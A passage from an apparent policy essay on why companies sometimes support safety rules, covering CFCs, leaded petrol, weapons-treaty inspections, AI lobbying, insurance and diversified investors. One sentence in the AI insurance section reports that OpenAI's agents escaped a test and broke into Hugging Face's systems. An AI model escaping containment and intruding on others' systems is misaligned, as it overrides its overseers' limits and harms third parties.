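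The pressure soon eased. The National Academy of Sciences, which had predicted an ozone loss of 16%, lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Nobody had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process caused it. The idea of a hole in the sky alarmed the public far more than a gradual decline had. Meanwhile, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales.

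In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran these growth rates through the standard models and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. In September the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont then did the same.

DuPont officials also understood that this could help their business. They projected that substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. The new chemicals required difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, so only a few large companies could make them.

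A ban can turn a poor business into a good one. In an invented example, a company sells 100 million kilograms of an old chemical a year at $1 per kilogram and makes five cents on each, or $5 million. It knows of a substitute that costs $5.50 per kilogram to make, but nobody will buy it while the old chemical is available. After a ban, customers buy 40 million kilograms of the substitute a year at $7 per kilogram. The company earns $1.50 on each, or $60 million a year, before the cost of new factories. These cost $300 million and last ten years, or $30 million a year ignoring interest. The company therefore makes $30 million a year, six times its old profit, while selling less than half as much.

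Customers may hardly notice the higher price. If a $500 refrigerator contains half a kilogram of the chemical, it costs $3 more to make. But some customers may find a way to do without the chemical. If sales fall to 20 million kilograms, the company only just recovers the cost of its factories. It needs to sell a little over 23 million kilograms to match its profit from the old product.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. DuPont supported it. The EPA had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years.

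### Profit, science or the threat of a law

Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont pursued its economic interests, but they also give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Profit alone can't have been enough. DuPont knew by the early 1980s that substitutes existed but could not compete without government help, yet it stopped researching them instead of lobbying for a ban. CFCs also brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987, as Falkner notes, so DuPont could give them up easily but had no urgent need to.

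*Du Pont's position on CFCs* (Glas, 1988) gives the company's own explanation, which is that it followed the evidence. The events of that spring lend it some support. Early in the year a group of senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and it refused, saying the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. One of its executives later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week.

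But DuPont had already committed to substitutes by then, so a phase-out mostly sped up a change it was already making. Science explains DuPont's 1986 change of position less well, because researchers did not firmly link the Antarctic hole to chlorine until after governments had signed the Protocol. In 1986 DuPont acted on model forecasts, after arguing for years that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation.

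The threat of a law fits the timing better. In 1986, Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. If they were right, DuPont would lose its old profits whatever it did. An American ban would leave its European rivals free to sell CFCs, as they had in the 1970s, while an international limit would bind them too.

The European producers had the same long-term interest in substitutes as DuPont but less to fear from their governments. They suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and they would accept limits only if their output could still grow a little. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The European producers also still had an aerosol market to lose, so weaker pressure from governments may not fully explain their resistance. Still, the comparison with DuPont suggests that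 producers support a profitable rule mainly when they already expect to lose the old business.

These conclusions call for some caution because Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on what DuPont officials chose to tell them. The ozone case also does not independently confirm Maxwell and Oye's theory that regulation works best when the regulated firms gain from it, because they had already used the case in their earlier work.

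DuPont's profits were less secure than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that parts needed none, rather than wait for a new solvent. World consumption of the CFC they had used fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol makers chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's substitutes. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt manufacturer to build hydrocarbon refrigerators, and within a few years such models had 90% of the household market.

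Congress also put a windfall profits tax on CFCs, whose price was likely to rise as supplies shrank. It limited the use of HCFCs, substitutes that also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, and warned Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. In 1992 American producers and users helped win an exemption that allowed HCFCs in air conditioning for large buildings until 2030. DuPont supported a global end to CFC use, but defended its own replacements much as it had once defended CFCs.

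### Carmakers and leaded petrol

General Motors helped create leaded petrol and, half a century later, helped get rid of it. Its researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stops engines from knocking, and until 1962 the company owned half of Ethyl, the firm that sold the additive. Lead damages the brain, especially in children, but carmakers turned against it for other reasons.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less of several pollutants. The most practical way to do this was with a catalytic converter, in which exhaust gases react on a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal. Lead from petrol coats the metal and ruins it. General Motors' president, Edward Cole, called for unleaded fuel in 1970, and the EPA required large petrol stations to sell it from July 1974. Most new American cars had converters from the 1975 model year.

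Unlike DuPont, the carmakers had no substitute to sell. They needed oil refiners to change their gasoline so that new cars could meet the exhaust standards. The fuel rule put part of the cost of cleaner exhaust on refiners and additive makers. Ethyl sued to block the EPA's wider limits on lead in gasoline and lost in 1976. The carmakers also lobbied against the exhaust standards and won several delays.

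They also had an interest in unleaded fuel only for the cars that needed it. Millions of older cars could still run on leaded petrol, and removing lead from their fuel required evidence about health. Annest and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, found that average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37% over those four years, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the remaining lead by about 90%. A complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

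Carmakers therefore sped up the removal of lead from gasoline, which protected many children from harm, although their reason for wanting it had little to do with children. If engineers had invented a converter that tolerated lead, the companies would have had no commercial reason to help.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Chemical companies also gained, though less obviously, from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into civilian factories. Many ordinary chemicals can be made into weapons. For instance, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink is one step away from mustard gas.

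The chemical industry once opposed treaties against chemical weapons. Companies that had made poison gas in the First World War lobbied successfully against American ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) traces the industry's change of position to the Vietnam War, when the outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could badly damage their image.

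In 1978, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90% of American chemical capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. American companies no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. The association also expected better terms if it helped shape the treaty, and it knew that supporting the ban would look good and opposing it would look very bad.

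The association then helped to write the inspection procedures. Companies feared that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets, so the treaty gave them advance notice, limits on the length of visits and the right to negotiate what inspectors could see. In 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts proposed extending inspections beyond the makers of certain chemicals, who were mostly in Western countries, to many other plants around the world. Any one plant would then face a small chance of a visit, and competitors in developing countries would share the burden. The negotiators adopted a narrower version of this plan.

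Opponents argued that the treaty would help big companies at the expense of small ones. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, quoted former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying that large companies' skill at dealing with bureaucracies "serves as a sort of barrier to entry" to smaller firms. Helms added that the association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses.

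The association's president, Frederick Webber, replied that a third of its members had sales of less than $100 million. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 sites to file reports, more than 90 percent of them on a simple three-page form, and about 40 routine inspections a year. A form this short would be a poor way to drive competitors out of business, although the Office of Technology Assessment had found that paperwork burdens small firms more than large ones. An association of smaller chemical manufacturers also supported the treaty.

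The industry also stood to lose money if the United States stayed out, because members would restrict their chemical trade with countries that had not joined. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, cites the association's estimate that this could put $600 million a year in sales at risk, about 1% of the industry's exports of more than $60 billion. That risk was reason enough to lobby, but it can't explain why the association had backed a ban since 1978, long before anyone had agreed on the treaty's terms.

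On 24 April 1997, the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the treaty needed (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Ratifies CWC*, 1997). Industry support probably helped, because it weakened the argument that the treaty would harm American business.

### Why drug companies resisted them

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) also supported the chemical treaty, but it was much less willing to accept inspections for biological weapons. A 1972 treaty had banned these weapons without any means of checking compliance, and in 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections.

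According to Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, PhRMA accepted that a country could request an inspection if it suspected cheating, but wanted three-quarters of the new organisation's governing council to approve each request. The American government wanted a simple majority. Seachrist, in the trade publication BioWorld, describes a letter in which life-science companies offered extensive declarations of their activities but opposed random or routine visits, which they thought were unlikely to catch anyone.

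They had some grounds for this. A country needs tonnes of mustard gas and a large plant to make a useful weapon, but Tucker notes that a few kilograms of dried anthrax can be enough. A 50-litre fermentor could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. Vaccine makers also grow dangerous microbes for good reasons, so inspectors can't identify a weapons plant by its equipment alone. They have to learn what the company is making and why, which brings them close to the knowledge that drug companies most want to protect.

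Inspections also affected the reputations of chemical and drug companies differently. Chemical manufacturers improved their image by welcoming inspectors. *Industry's Role, Concerns and Interests* lists unwarranted damage to drug companies' reputations among PhRMA's concerns, along with the loss of trade secrets. A visit might make the public think that someone suspected a vaccine maker of producing germ weapons. A badly handled Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had already made companies more wary.

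The American government was also less committed to the biological protocol than to the chemical treaty. Colin Powell, a former head of the armed forces, had said that the chemical treaty affected no Defense Department programme. Inspectors under the biological protocol could have visited American laboratories that worked on defences against germ weapons, and the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments all wanted a less intrusive system.

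On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. The official reasons, given by the American negotiator Donald Mahley, were that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would endanger national security and confidential business information (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The talks ended in August without even an agreed final report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001).

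Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had caused the decision (USINFO 2001). He would be expected to deny it either way, but the Pentagon's objections could well have been enough on their own. The companies probably had more influence earlier, when they pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. Those limits weakened the protocol, which made it easier to dismiss as ineffective.

### Which AI rules developers support

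AI developers have supported some safety rules and opposed others. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. A month later TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reported that the company had asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. The table gives developers' public positions on four later measures.

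| Measure | Main content | In favour | Against, or wanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 1047** (2024; the governor vetoed it) | Safety plans, audits and liability for severe harm | Elon Musk, the head of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| **EU code of practice** (2025; voluntary) | A way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed | Meta refused; xAI signed only the safety chapter |
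| **California's SB 53** (2025; now law) | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| **New York's RAISE Act** (2025; now law) | Similar to SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic, though both wanted a federal law | Industry groups that opposed state rules |

Companies with similar products often disagreed, so the interests of "the AI industry" don't explain much of their positions. Meta's position has a plausible commercial explanation. It had released models that anyone could download and modify, and a developer can't easily monitor or withdraw such a model. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models on servers they control, so rules on monitoring cost them less.

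An early version of SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have allowed private organisations, with the state attorney general's approval, to certify AI systems. A certified developer would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, backed the idea.

A defence against lawsuits based on certification could be valuable to developers. If a developer expects to lose $200 million a year in lawsuits and certification halves that loss, it gains $100 million a year minus the cost of certification. It gains this even if the certifier is careless and the product is no safer, in which case injured people receive less compensation. Certifiers that depend on developers for business also have a reason to be lenient.

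The other bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. It offers developers no protection from lawsuits, but they might still benefit if customers came to trust audits more. Established auditors could also gain if registration kept out less qualified competitors. The two bills could complement each other, since certification does little for the public unless someone also checks the certifiers.

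### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture for opposite reasons. Some say the companies exaggerate dangers to win strict rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made this argument about licensing proposals in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Other critics say the companies use their influence to keep the rules weak.

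The research mostly concerns weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen of them described how companies set the agenda, for example by deciding which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people fear, but they can't show how often companies succeed in influencing policy or whether the resulting policy is worse.

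Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work to influence regulation. A company that develops its own tests and safety techniques can cite them as a reason for officials to rely on voluntary standards, which the industry controls. DuPont's scientists were in a similar position, because governments depended on chemical companies to tell them how quickly substitutes could replace CFCs. The paper shows how this influence might work for AI but does not measure how much it has changed any law. Companies' tests could also help a regulator write a binding rule.

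In its reply to Sacks, Anthropic relied on the details of SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies to protect start-ups. Even if compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be only 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold. SB 53 is therefore a weak tool for keeping out small competitors, much weaker than requiring a licence for every capable model with no such exemption.

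Developers also know more about their systems than anyone else, so officials can hardly write workable rules without them. The Office of Technology Assessment credited chemical companies with making inspections more practical. Wei and colleagues accept that industry participation is important to policymaking, but recommend more expertise in government and independent funding for research so that officials can check what companies tell them. Companies spend election money on both sides of the dispute over AI rules, so it is hard to describe them as a single industry capturing its regulator.

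In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). In March 2025 it had asked the federal government to override state AI laws and offered only a voluntary partnership in return, so binding rules are a larger concession. National rules could still save OpenAI money if they replaced a growing number of state laws.

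DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol partly because it was milder than the American law the company expected. Governments tightened the treaty several times as substitutes became available, and Congress could tighten a mild AI law in the same way. But if that law stopped states from passing stricter rules, the public would have to wait for Congress to act.

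## Insurers, courts and investors

Some companies gain from safety even though they don't make products. An insurer that covers accidents loses money on each one, so it has a reason to prevent them. Courts affect how strong that reason is by deciding who must pay whom after an accident. Investors can also lose money, especially if they own shares in all the other companies that an accident would damage.

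### How prevention can pay

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 steam boilers. Each has a 0.5% chance of exploding in any year, and an explosion costs the insurer $50,000. It should expect five explosions a year and $250,000 in claims. If it spends $100,000 a year on inspections that halve the explosion rate, its expected claims fall by $125,000 and it saves $25,000 overall. It can also charge less, because the premium it needs to break even falls from $250 per boiler to $225.

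But insurance also creates moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. An uninsured owner who puts off a repair risks his own $50,000. Suppose that insured owners grow a little careless and the explosion rate rises to 0.7%. Inspections that halve the rate bring it down to 0.35%, which is lower than it was without insurance. If owners grow so careless that the rate reaches 1.2%, the same inspections bring it down only to 0.6%, which is higher than it was without insurance. Yet these inspections are more profitable for the insurer, because they save it $300,000. An insurer may therefore spend heavily on safety even where insurance has made accidents more common.

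Trout lists several ways insurers can fight moral hazard. They can leave part of each loss with the customer, charge riskier customers more, monitor customers, refuse to cover anyone who ignores a safety standard, or refuse to pay a customer who was grossly negligent. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

Competition can weaken an insurer's incentive to inspect. If the first insurer pays for inspections and the repairs last, each boiler then costs only $125 a year in claims. A rival that inspects nothing could insure those boilers for $150 each and take the customers. An insurer that expects this will probably inspect less.

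The insurer also ignores any harm it doesn't have to pay for. Suppose each explosion does another $150,000 of harm to passers-by, who never sue, and the inspections cost $200,000. The inspections would prevent 2.5 explosions a year and $500,000 of harm, but they would save the insurer only $125,000, so it wouldn't pay for them. If courts made boiler owners compensate the passers-by, and the insurer covered that liability, the inspections would save the insurer the full $500,000.

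### Exploding boilers

Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Crews often kept up steam at the dock, but the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. As the water level dropped, the fire weakened the exposed metal.

In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress then passed the first federal safety regulation, which relied partly on the courts by making an explosion itself evidence of the owner's negligence. But few victims sued, partly because many owners could not be made to pay damages. The law also required inspections, but it gave inspectors no standard to apply. Their only income was the $5 that the owner paid for each inspection, and many of them hardly looked at the boiler.

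A second law, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service. Its inspectors had to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat had to carry a safety valve in a locked case, where the crew could not tamper with it. Shipowners on the east coast tended to oppose legislation, but those on the western rivers wanted the government to take over the cost of inspections. Owners also pushed for the licensing of engineers, perhaps because it shifted some of the cost of training to others. They also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

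Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the effect of the 1838 and 1852 laws on the western rivers by measuring boiler explosions per person-mile travelled. The 1838 law made no measurable difference. After the 1852 law, explosions averaged 2.4 per billion person-miles from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 6.4 expected from the earlier trend. Their main estimate for deaths implies a fall of more than 80%.

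River travel had been getting safer long before the 1852 law. The explosion rate fell from about 44 per billion person-miles in the late 1820s to about 8 in the five years up to 1852, as builders improved their boilers and gauges and added pumps that kept running at the dock. In 1853 the rate was 77% below the predicted one, but by 1860 the gap had shrunk to 42%, so the law may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. The estimate also depends on only three to ten explosions a year. Still, it is fairly good evidence that inspections prevent explosions when they are competent but not when they are perfunctory.

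Private insurers applied the same idea to factories. According to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days in the 1850s, and many factory owners expected to lose a worker or two. A club of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, discussed selling insurance together with an inspection. The inspection would make the boiler safer, and the insurance would guarantee the inspector's work, because his employer would pay if he did it badly.

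Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB) was founded in 1866, a year after the steamboat Sultana exploded and killed more than 1,800 people. Its "Hartford Standards" soon became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers. HSB showed that a private firm could support itself through inspections, but its own history gives no figure for how many explosions its inspectors prevented, so the steamboat law is better evidence that inspections work.

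### Car insurers change sides

For decades American carmakers blamed accidents on drivers and claimed that a car's design could do little to make a serious crash survivable. Car insurers at first agreed and campaigned for driver education and traffic laws. *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior* (Wiley 2014) recounts how injury researchers eventually convinced insurers that better car design would save more lives and more money. The insurers then paid for research into vehicle safety standards and lobbied to make them law.

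The research showed that most deaths and serious injuries happened when a crash threw people against the inside of the car or out of it. Cars could be designed to prevent many of these injuries and deaths, however badly people drove. William Haddon, a doctor who held this view, became the first head of the federal road safety agency after Congress passed a car safety law in 1966. He later ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurers' research organisation. One of the agency's first rules required seat belts in cars, but few people wore them, so the agency turned to airbags, which work automatically.

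An insurer can inspect a boiler, but it can't redesign a car by changing its policies, so insurers needed the government to set a rule. Suppose airbags would cut injury claims by $1 billion a year. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save $200 million, enough to pay for a campaign by itself even though its rivals would benefit too. This would make the insurers what Olson calls a privileged group. But competition would eventually force them to pass much of the saving on to drivers through lower premiums, which weakens the incentive.

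Ford and General Motors helped develop airbags but later opposed rules requiring them. In the early 1970s the government ordered carmakers to install either automatic protection or, as a temporary alternative, a device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants fastened their belts. Manufacturers chose the device, but drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned rules requiring it. The Carter administration issued a new rule requiring airbags or automatic belts, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration withdrew that rule in 1981 because carmakers planned to comply with automatic belts that people could detach.

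State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not withdraw the rule without a proper explanation. The Court said that if people could detach the belts, the government should at least have considered requiring airbags. The decision did not require airbags, but it reopened a dispute that the carmakers thought they had won.

The following year Elizabeth Dole, the transport secretary, ordered automatic belts or airbags in all new cars after 1989, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws that met certain criteria. Some of the state laws were weak. Missouri's set a penalty of $5, according to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001). The exemption never took effect, and in 1991 Congress in effect made airbags compulsory.

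Carmakers had warned about the cost of airbags. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, found that carmakers' cost forecasts tended to be too high, sometimes on purpose, while those of the government and campaigners were often too low. Costs fell sharply once airbags went into mass production, and the rule requiring them had little effect on car sales.

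The federal road safety agency estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. Early airbags also killed some children and small adults, and insurers and carmakers then worked together on safer designs.

It is hard to say how much credit the insurers deserve for this. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) points out that airbags beat automatic belts because customers thought airbags were safer, and that airbags spread to other countries mainly through customer demand. Albaum had been an officer of a car insurer and a director of the insurers' institute, which supported his study, so one might expect him to give insurers more credit. Without State Farm's lawsuit, though, American drivers would probably have waited longer for the experience with airbags that created the demand.

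### When insurance reduces harm

Boilers and cars suited insurers unusually well. Accidents were common enough to show what caused them, and a boiler changed little in the months after an inspection. Trout tried to work out in general when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. He first considered how badly firms would behave without insurance, because an insurer can't improve on firms that already take proper care. He then considered whether insurers are able and willing to do better.

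Firms already have some reason to avoid accidents that hurt their own customers. If an AI system ruins a customer's accounts, other customers may leave. They are less likely to leave if the system breaks into a stranger's computer while doing what its user wanted. People also tend to underestimate disasters that haven't happened yet, and a firm may count on a government bailout if one happens. Trout therefore sees a larger role for insurance where the victims are outsiders and the harm would be catastrophic.

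Whether insurers use this room depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on market structure. For AI, Trout would like one specialised insurer to cover the few leading developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. If it had no competitors, nobody could undercut it after it had paid for inspections. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would then pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to want strict inspectors.

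He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns, because the risk would never leave the company. He doesn't expect such an arrangement to appear unless a law requires developers to buy the cover. He thinks a requirement to insure against every kind of AI accident would be worse, because it would spread the insurers' effort over routine risks that markets already discourage.

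Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), could gain from a legal requirement to buy insurance, though he says it did not pay for the research. His conclusion only partly suits the industry, since he thinks that insurance often fails to reduce harm and that the market won't fix this by itself.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz challenged the idea that insurers regulate well. Drawing on the sceptics, Trout writes that insurers underprice risks to win customers, don't coordinate with each other, and sometimes help customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Everyone agrees that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often this happens and whether lawmakers can rely on it.

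Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity, applied this scepticism to AI in 2025, drawing mainly on the example of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers could have done for computer networks what Hartford did for boilers, but for years many competed on price and relied on questionnaires instead of inspections. After a break-in, lawyers often ran the investigation and discouraged written reports, because victims might use them in court against the insurer's customer. This kept insurers from learning which precautions worked.

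Cyber risk is also harder to insure than boiler risk, because hackers change their methods when defences improve and one flaw in a popular program can produce thousands of claims in the same week. Many insurers began to act as regulators only after ransomware losses surged around 2020 and hurt their own business. They then raised their prices steeply and began to demand basic precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login.

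Nuclear insurance is closer to what Trout wants, and its record is mixed. American insurers cover reactors through a pool in which each takes a share of every policy, so they don't undercut one another, and the pool sends its own engineers to inspect the plants. The utilities also own a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants. But the Price-Anderson Act caps liability to the public. Federal inspectors and the industry's own peer inspectors also visit the plants, and serious accidents are so rare that nobody can tell whose inspections prevented them. The pool's liability premiums are also too small to pay for many engineers.

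### AI insurance in late 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before AI was a widespread concern, and they neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent" in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers have collected no premium for much of this risk, and many are preparing to get rid of it.

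The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published a set of optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation from a company's general liability policy, and the other two remove parts of that cover.

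By the end of July 2026, insurers had filed 4,078 records of such exclusions with regulators in 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 were in force. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* cites an insurance marketplace for these figures. A filing only allows an insurer to use the exclusion, so the numbers don't show how many customers have lost cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout so far as limited.

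Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is fighting the exclusions. The head of its brokerage business called them a "backward step" in a letter to leading insurers, and said Marsh would advise clients to seek cover from other insurers if an insurer imposed them. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh negotiates for companies that buy insurance, so it would be expected to oppose any loss of cover.

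Insurers' AI exclusions affect politics as well as customers. Car insurers lobbied for airbags because they were paying for the injuries. An insurer that has excluded AI has no AI claims to reduce, so it has little reason to lobby for AI safety laws. If the exclusions spread, the public may lose the kind of support that insurers gave it on airbags.

Some insurers are instead selling cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, the reinsurance company that now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. It would apply when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) exceed their authority, leak data or produce unsafe output, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

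AIUC has written a security and reliability standard for AI agents and ties its insurance to that standard, an approach close to Hartford's original idea. The company has raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's short post about an interview with one of its founders. Before agreeing to cover a system, insurers often run simulated tests to see how frequently it makes mistakes. These tests can work as an audit, but if the developer updates the system every few weeks, it may soon behave differently from the version the insurer tested.

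In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Existing insurance policies might cover the two companies unevenly. Hugging Face's cyber insurance would probably cover much of its loss, because such policies usually cover a break-in whoever or whatever is responsible. The developer's position is less certain, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Its professional liability policy would generally pay only if somebody could show that the company itself, and not just its agent, had done something wrong.

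None of this covers catastrophic harm. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says the largest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Trout's earlier estimate of about $20 billion was for what commercial insurers might be able to cover, not what anyone was selling.

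A small policy gives an insurer very little reason to prevent a large disaster. If an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm, the expected harm is $50 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million expects to lose only $50,000 a year, so it would not spend more than $50,000 a year to prevent the disaster. It might still insist on precautions against smaller accidents, and some of those precautions could also make a disaster less likely.

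Some people in the industry want the federal government to cover the largest losses. This could make it easier for insurers to enter the market, but it would also leave developers with less to fear from large losses, as the Price-Anderson Act did for reactor makers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist, proposes a mutual insurer instead. The frontier AI companies would fund it themselves, and it would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research.

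Some people want more AI insurance for reasons other than safety. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues for policies that would make insurance speed up the use of AI. Safety and faster adoption can be compatible, since Hartford's customers wanted to run their boilers and to do so safely. The two aims conflict when an insurer has to decide whether to refuse a customer.

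David Sacks, now a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could put pressure on executives directly. Under the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September 2026, staff may report safety problems internally. If executives ignored such a report, an insurer might in some cases refuse to cover their personal liability. This would give executives a strong reason to act on warnings, but it might also give them a reason to prevent staff from putting warnings in writing, as lawyers came to do with reports on cyberattacks.

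### Investors who own everything

Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so they can ignore any harm beyond that, just as a judgment-proof firm can. Anthropic warned in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Bloomberg Law reported that investors had ordered six times as many shares as the company was offering. They may have ignored the warning, or they may have believed it and still thought the shares were worth the price, since staying out would not have protected them from a catastrophe.

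An investor who owns a little of every company has more to lose, because a disaster caused by one company can reduce the value of the others. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of an AI company worth $1 trillion and 1% of all other listed companies, together worth $60 trillion. Skipping a precaution could raise the AI company's value by $20 billion, but it would also add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cut the value of the other companies by 10%. The fund would gain $200 million on its AI shares and lose $600 million on average on the rest. The fund should therefore want the company to take the precaution, while a founder whose whole fortune is in the company would want to skip it.

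Such a fund should also care less about which company wins a race. If it owns equal shares of two rivals, it loses little when one overtakes the other, so it has little reason to want either to cut corners to get ahead.

The argument has some gaps. A disaster could kill many people without moving share prices much, and the fund's calculation would leave out those deaths. Fund managers also don't own the money they manage. If a manager earns a yearly fee of 0.05% of the fund's assets, preventing that $400 million average loss is worth only $200,000 a year to the manager. Every competing fund benefits just as much, so even very rich funds face Olson's collective action problem.

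Climate change has been diversified investors' biggest chance so far to act on this reasoning, with mixed results. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the oil company's board. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, each backed some of its candidates. But Engine No. 1 had campaigned largely on Exxon's poor returns, which would concern any shareholder, diversified or not.

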